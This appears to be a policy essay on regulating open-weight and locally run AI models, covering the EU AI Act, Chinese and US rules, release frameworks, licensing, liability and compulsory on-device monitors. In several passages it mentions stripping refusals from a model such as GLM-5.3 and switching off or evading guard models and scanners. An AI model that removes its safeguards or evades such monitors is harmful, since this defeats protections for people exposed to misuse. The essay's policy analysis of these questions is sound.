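A requirement is reasonable if it passes four tests:

1. **Ability:** the person or company it binds can comply.
2. **Checking:** someone else can find out whether they have.
3. **Effect:** it reduces harm from those who wouldn't have complied voluntarily.
4. **Proportion:** its cost to privacy and lawful use is proportionate to the harm it prevents.

Publishers could not comply with a law requiring them to delete a dangerous model from every computer. A law requiring every owner to run a guard model would be easier to comply with, since small guards fit on many machines. But nobody could check compliance without searching people's homes, and a fraudster would switch the guard off.

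Those who wouldn't comply voluntarily include firms that skip testing to save money as well as criminals, and a fine may well persuade the firms to test. A requirement can therefore count as effective even if it does nothing about fraudsters, as long as lawmakers don't present it as a defence against them.

### Publishers and modifiers under the EU AI Act

Many legal frameworks don't yet distinguish open-weight models from closed ones, according to Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026). The EU's AI Act does distinguish them. Its rules for general-purpose models apply to the *provider*, the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes providers based outside the EU, such as Chinese or American publishers.

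Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, a provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If it releases the weights under a free and open-source licence and publishes information on the model's architecture and use, it needs only the copyright policy and the summary, neither of which does much to make an agent safer.

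The exemption doesn't apply to models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to test them, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Publishing the weights weakens the last two duties, because a provider can report only the incidents that someone tells it about, and there is little point in guarding weights that anyone can download. Özcan and colleagues explain that the voluntary Code of Practice accompanying the Act acknowledges this difficulty and encourages publishers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) still finds significant gaps in both the Act and the Code.

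The threshold is also a poor fit for models that run at home. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a 30-billion-parameter model reaches 10²⁵ operations only after about 56 trillion tokens. A small model can therefore be quite capable and stay below the threshold, though the European Commission can still designate it as a systemic risk for other reasons, such as its abilities or number of users.

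Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough measure, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest checking whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Anthropic used about 2,200 processor hours to remove GLM-5.3's refusals. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the full speed of an H100, that comes to about 8 × 10²¹ operations. For a model at the systemic-risk threshold, a third of the original computing is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about 400 times as much.

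A person who strips out a model's refusals and uploads the result isn't a provider if the only test is how much computing the change used. A regulator could still argue that the change significantly affected the model's risk, but the computing test doesn't capture the modification that matters most for misuse. A better test would be based on what the modified model will do that the original refused to do.

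### Deployers and private users under the EU AI Act

The Act's main duties for deployers apply only to *high-risk* systems, such as those that rank job applicants, assess people's credit or sort emergency patients. Article 26 requires these deployers to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, assign trained people to oversee it, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The logging duty covers logs under the deployer's control, which in a fully local deployment means all of them.

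An agent that sorts invoices is very unlikely to count as high-risk. The clinic's agent probably wouldn't count either while it only files letters, but it might if it decided which patients a doctor should see first. The clinic could then face a heavier burden than a customer of a finished product, because an organisation that assembles a high-risk system for its own use is also that system's provider. It would have to produce the technical documentation and show that the system meets the Act's requirements, which a supplier would otherwise do.

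These duties aren't in force yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment of 8 July, postponed them. *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* says the Act as a whole is not on hold, since the amendment cancelled nothing already in force and added two bans.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Bans on nudification apps and on AI that generates child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
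| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk AI in products under other EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

A nudification app turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude without that person's consent. The Act's general exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover banned practices, so a developer can't avoid the ban by giving the app away with its source code.

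Someone who uses such an app at home is treated differently, because Article 2 exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the law's obligations. The ban therefore applies to those who make and supply the apps, while users answer to criminal law. A separate EU directive requires member states to make it a crime by June 2027 to share manipulated intimate images without consent when this is likely to cause serious harm. This division makes sense for local AI more widely, because the police can find suppliers by looking at what is on offer, and users when victims complain, without monitoring everyone's computer.

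### China

China's rules also depend on whether anyone offers a service to the public. The 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI cover both open and closed models, but exempt companies and research institutions that don't provide a generative AI service to the public in China. They therefore don't apply to a firm that runs an agent only to process its own invoices.

On 14 September 2026, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which gives guidance and sets no penalties. According to Tse and colleagues, the committee wants model providers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and their own security responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses. (They cite version 3.0 but call it 2.0 at one point, so some of this advice may be older.) A publisher can easily do all of this,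 and anyone can check by reading the download page. However, the effect is limited because a warning helps only people who want to act on it.

In October China's commerce ministry proposed more forceful measures, export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but exempts technology already public through open-source releases, and it simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Existing copies of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro would be unaffected. But many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so if the ministry became slow to license new ones, it could limit what people run at home more than any foreign monitoring law could.

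It isn't clear that Beijing wants this. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for openness in AI in one of his four points and for security and control in the next. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that the government hasn't yet decided how to balance the two.

### The United States

In the United States, the states have legislated first. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law counts making a model available for others to modify or copy as deployment, so it covers open-weight releases. New York's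 RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but requires reports within 72 hours. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois also passed a frontier-model bill this year.

California's threshold is ten times the EU's, so no model that fits on a gaming card is likely to reach it. The state's law puts no duties on people who run someone else's model for themselves. Its incident reporting has the same weakness as the EU's when the weights are public, because the developer often learns about an incident after everyone else.

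The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan bill, is one of several competing proposals in Congress. Its sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The November outline (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo outside checks, with civil penalties for violations. It would also give the government emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger, and let states adopt stricter rules.

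The emergency power would work well against a hosted model. Once the weights are public, an order could stop American companies from hosting the model or offering new downloads, but it couldn't reach copies on private disks. To be useful for open-weight models, the power would have to apply before release, so somebody would have to recognise the danger from test results alone.

Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have considered a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. Their draft would override state AI laws, while the SAFE AI Act would leave room for them. A third proposal, the Great American AI Act, includes studies of open-source models and cybersecurity, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

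### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

None of these laws specifies how dangerous a model has to be before its publisher should keep the weights private. Tse and colleagues tried to do so in a framework published in November 2026. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.ai.

The framework sorts models into three zones:

| Zone | Condition | What the publisher does |
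|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that others have modified | Releases the weights, with documentation, and watches for reports of harm |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures by the publisher and hosting platforms | Releases in stages, or gives access only to vetted users |
| Red | The model crosses a red line, for example in cyberattacks or biological threats | Suspends the release |

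Open-weight models differ most from hosted ones in the yellow zone, because a hosting company can keep managing a moderately dangerous model after launch, while a publisher has to do that work before it releases the weights.

For the same reason, the framework sets lower capability thresholds for open release. Suppose a hosted model enters the red zone when it scores 60 on a test of hacking skill. An open-weight model scores 50 as released, but a skilled team can fine-tune it to score 65. The open-weight model should count as being in the red zone, even though a hosted model could score higher than 50 and still be permitted.

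The judgement depends on the model's capability, the settings in which people will use it, who might misuse it, and how well society can withstand the harm. For example, a hacking model is less dangerous if most organisations install security fixes within days. Publishers should also compare their models with those already available, and test most intensively any that exceed the best closed models.

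This is a sensible guide to what questions to ask, but it is too vague to be a basis for law because it gives no number for how much lower the thresholds should be and no formula for combining the factors. Two honest publishers could put the same model in different zones, and a publisher in a hurry could argue that its model belongs in the green zone. A regulator would need to specify the tests and the budget for the simulated tampering.

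Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then opened wider access through its own service, and published the weights two weeks after the launch. The delay gave defenders some time with the model before attackers could run it privately, and Z.ai could still have decided not to publish the weights. Two weeks helps with fixing flaws found with the model in that time, but it doesn't make the safeguards any harder to remove once the weights are public.

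### Should publishers need permission?

A government could go further and require a licence before anyone releases a sufficiently capable model. Publication is irreversible, and the people who bear the risk have no say in the decision. Özcan argues in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that without substantial progress on standards, each new release is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public". Özcan and colleagues also point out that one company can currently publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A licence would hold both companies to the same standard without monitoring users.

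Opponents worry that licensing would protect large companies from competition. A start-up finds it harder than a large company to pay for months of testing. An industry letter hosted by Nvidia asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", as ComplexDiscovery reports, and OpenAI and Google signed it. The number of signatories later passed 230, according to dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*. That essay supports open weights, arguing that organisations should control their own infrastructure instead of depending on a few providers.

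A high threshold resolves much of this. If only models near the frontier in dangerous skills need a licence, the small models that most people run are exempt. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as a public good, although his company sells closed models and critics accused it of wanting a ban. He supports mandatory testing for capable models, whether open or closed. The two sides therefore disagree less about the principle than about where to set the threshold and who should set it.

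The harder objection is that a licence binds only publishers within the government's jurisdiction. If the United States refuses a licence and an equally capable model appears abroad a month later, the refusal has denied Americans a domestic model and delayed attackers by only a month. A licensing authority can account for this by considering how much a release adds to what is already public. Sometimes a release will add very little, and the authority should then grant the licence. When a model would be the first of its kind, a delay of even a few months gives defenders time to fix the flaws it can find.

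In the United States, a licensing requirement also has to comply with the First Amendment. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, suggests what those protections might be. The Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly and carry the burden of proof, and required that the applicant get a prompt hearing in court. For a model, this would mean a fixed deadline and published criteria, so that officials couldn't block a release by never answering.

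### Liability and safe harbours

Under liability, publishers would decide for themselves and pay if they decide badly. Officials would not have to predict which models will cause harm, and a publisher that knows its model's weaknesses would have a reason to fix them.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person who suffers injury, damage to private property or loss of personal data can claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for the whole product, including the free part. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can become liable as its manufacturer.

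For local agents, this puts the cost mostly on companies that sell finished products, which can choose a better model or add a sandbox. It is less clear how the exemption applies to a company that gives away weights while selling a hosted version. A firm that loses money to a fraudster's agent also can't recover it under the directive, which doesn't cover purely financial losses or the losses of companies.

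Deliberate misuse is hard for any liability rule to handle. The victim has to show which model the attacker used, and then that the publisher should answer for what a stranger did with a modified copy. Tse and colleagues say it is unsettled who is responsible after a harmful modification. A strict rule could also backfire, since a volunteer who shares a small model can't insure against a billion-dollar claim, and a company may avoid tests whose results would later be evidence against it.

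A *safe harbour* deals with that last problem by protecting publishers who take specified precautions. The RISE Act, a US Senate bill from 2025, would have shielded developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their products, provided the developer published a description of the model and its known limits. One objection is that companies would do only the paperwork. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by protecting only publishers who let an independent tester try to remove the safeguards within a stated budget. To keep the protection, they would also have to publish the result and delay release if it was bad. A publisher that concealed a test would lose the protection.

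The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a different kind of safe harbour. American laboratories want an antitrust exemption so they can cooperate against the theft and copying of their models. To get it, they would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. This is meant to give developers an alternative to Chinese models, which outside tests have found easier to jailbreak and hijack. It would help the willing owner of an invoice agent, who needs a model that resists planted instructions. It would not restrain a hostile owner, and the schedule would pressure evaluators to approve each release on time.

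### Controls at chokepoints

Governments can also control something a model needs, rather than the model itself. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. The largest open-weight models need data-centre processors, which only a few companies make. These processors are much easier to count than downloads, and companies that rent them out can check who their customers are. Outside computing, laboratories that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, whatever model the customer consulted.

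These controls score well on ability and checking. They don't affect most private users, and they work even against someone who has removed every safeguard. However, they cover only particular harms and model sizes. A fraudster running a model on a gaming card would face only the bank's controls. They also become less useful as small models improve, since a task that needs a server today may run on a single card in a year.

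Just Security is more sceptical about using export controls to keep a lead in AI. It accepts that they may buy time but expects them to fail when innovation spreads worldwide through open releases and fine-tuning. That is a strong argument against trying to stop the spread of models, but a weaker one against screening DNA orders, whose purpose isn't to buy time.

### The case for AI that nobody monitors

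Some people see the absence of oversight as the main benefit of local AI. An agent that can read someone's files, messages and calendar has access to more information about that person than almost any other program. A government can demand those records if a company holds them, and can cut off the agent if it depends on a company.

The second danger has a precedent. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers, as Khawam recounts. A journalist or opposition party running an open-weight model on their own hardware would not have lost access. Officials may have had good reasons in that case, but the next government able to cut off access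 this way may not.

The state doesn't need to watch every agent to protect victims of crime. Fraud and computer intrusion are crimes whatever tool the criminal uses, and a judge can authorise a search of one suspect's computer on the basis of evidence. These searches often come too late to prevent the first harm, and victims can fairly object that they never agreed to bear it so that others could run agents unmonitored. But societies already accept this limitation for most crimes.

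The argument is weakest for harms so large that even one would be unacceptable, but that doesn't mean the state should monitor private computers to prevent them. The right to run a model in private doesn't include a right to have every possible capability published, so a government can restrict what goes into a public release without interfering with what people do with it at home.

### The dispute over client-side scanning

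A law could still require a monitor on every personal device. Governments and companies have argued for years about a similar idea, *client-side scanning*, which means checking content on the user's own device instead of on a company's server.

Apple announced the best-known example of on-device scanning in August 2021. Before uploading a photo to iCloud, an iPhone would compare a fingerprint of the image with those of known child sexual abuse material. After about 30 matches, Apple would be able to open the matching images, and a person would review them before Apple reported the account. Apple postponed the plan within a month and abandoned it in December 2022. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to detect such material, which in practice would have required on-device scanning for encrypted services. In November 2025 the EU's member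 states agreed on a position without compulsory scanning.

Fourteen security researchers set out the objections to scanning on users' devices in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). Once scanning software is on everyone's device, only the list of what it looks for limits it to child abuse material. A government can demand additions to the list, and users can't tell what is on it. The software also gives attackers a new target. Criminals can avoid it by altering images or using other programs, while everyone else stays under surveillance. Within weeks of Apple's announcement, outsiders extracted a version of its fingerprinting program and made pairs of different images with the same fingerprint. Apple replied that a second check on its servers would catch such cases.

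Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and GCHQ, disagreed. In 2022 they argued that client-side scanning could be safe in many situations. They suggested, for example, that several independent child-protection groups could control the list, so that no single government could add to it. This is a reasonable answer to secret additions, but it doesn't help if a parliament openly votes to widen the list, or if the device is sold in a country with no independent groups.

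A compulsory monitor for agents would share these problems and be worse in several ways. Apple's system checked only photos being uploaded to Apple's servers, and users could avoid it by turning off uploads. A fully local agent uploads nothing, so the monitor would have to inspect activity that never leaves the home. Apple compared images with a list of known files, but no such list exists for harmful agent actions. The monitor would have to judge intent, and the guards that fit on home computers often get this wrong. If ten million people each ran an agent that had 100 harmless actions checked a day, even a monitor that wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 would raise 100,000 false alarms every day.

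It would also be easier to evade. Apple controls what runs on an iPhone, but the owner of an ordinary computer can install another operating system. To prevent this, the law would have to forbid computers that run unapproved software, which would affect far more people than use agents.

A monitor that blocks an action and reports to nobody is easier to defend than one that reports on its user. Many printers and image editors already refuse to process banknotes, and few people regard that as surveillance. Such a block reveals nothing about the user, and a mistaken one inconveniences them without accusing them of anything. But banknotes carry patterns designed for machines to recognise, and there is no equivalent for a fraudulent email or a break-in. A local block also stops only people who can't remove it. It makes sense as a default setting in agent software, where careless users benefit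 and the owner can turn it off, but not as a legal duty on the owner.

### What to ask of each party

Publishers should have to test how harmful a capable model can become when modified, publish the results and release the model in stages. They can do the testing before release, and openness makes checking easier here because anyone with the hardware can download the model and repeat the tests. The duty will improve the conduct of careless publishers but will not affect those the law cannot reach. It should depend on both what a model can do and how much computing went into it, so that most small models stay exempt.

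The law can reasonably require hosting platforms to act on specific complaints, explain their decisions and block exact copies of files they have removed. The EU's Digital Services Act already takes roughly this approach. It makes hosting services accept notices of illegal content and give reasons when they remove something, but forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor. A model that doesn't refuse requests isn't illegal in itself, so lawmakers would have to define which models a platform must remove, perhaps those that uploaders advertise for crime. Identity checks are reasonable for a few very capable models. Requiring them for every download would create a record of who reads and runs what, and someone determined to misuse a model would get the file elsewhere.

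Makers of agent software and devices have unusual influence over careless owners, who rarely change default settings. The law could require these makers to ship their products with a sandbox turned on, a private log, confirmation of irreversible actions and several years of security updates. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require secure default settings and security updates for most software and devices sold commercially. An inspector can check the defaults by installing the product. Owners should still be able to change them, because researchers and programmers have good reasons to, and locking the settings would mainly inconvenience people who mean no harm.

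Organisations that deploy agents can take on the graded duties described for the clinic. A regulator can ask for the test results and logs, and attestation can add evidence where the stakes justify the hardware it requires. Small firms need the shortest list of duties, or they may hide their agents instead of registering or documenting them.

Private users should have no duty to monitor themselves. They remain responsible for the harm they cause, and a bank or website can set its own conditions for automated access.

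| Requirement | Ability | Checking | Effect on those who wouldn't volunteer | Cost to privacy and lawful use | Reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher tests modified versions and stages the release | Yes | Outsiders can repeat the tests | Good on careless publishers, none on those out of reach | Low if limited to highly capable models | Yes |
| Publisher monitors or recalls released copies | No | – | None | High | No |
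| Platform acts on complaints and blocks known files | Yes | Public listings and published reasons | Slows casual misusers | Low, with a right of appeal | Yes |
| Platform identifies everyone who downloads any model | Mostly | Yes | Small, since copies exist elsewhere | High | No |
| Software maker ships safe defaults and updates | Yes | Install the product and look | Good on careless owners, little on hostile ones | Low if owners can change them | Yes |
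| Device maker prevents owners from running unapproved models | Only on locked devices | Yes | Some, until people buy or keep other devices | Very high | No |
| Deploying organisation tests, logs and names someone responsible | Yes | Audits and records | Good on firms that would cut corners | Moderate, mainly for staff privacy | Yes, in line with the agent's reach |
| Private user runs a compulsory monitor | Often | Only by intruding on the home | Very small | Very high | No |
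| Private user answers for harm caused | Yes | Evidence from victims, searches with a warrant | Some, through deterrence | Low for everyone else | Yes |
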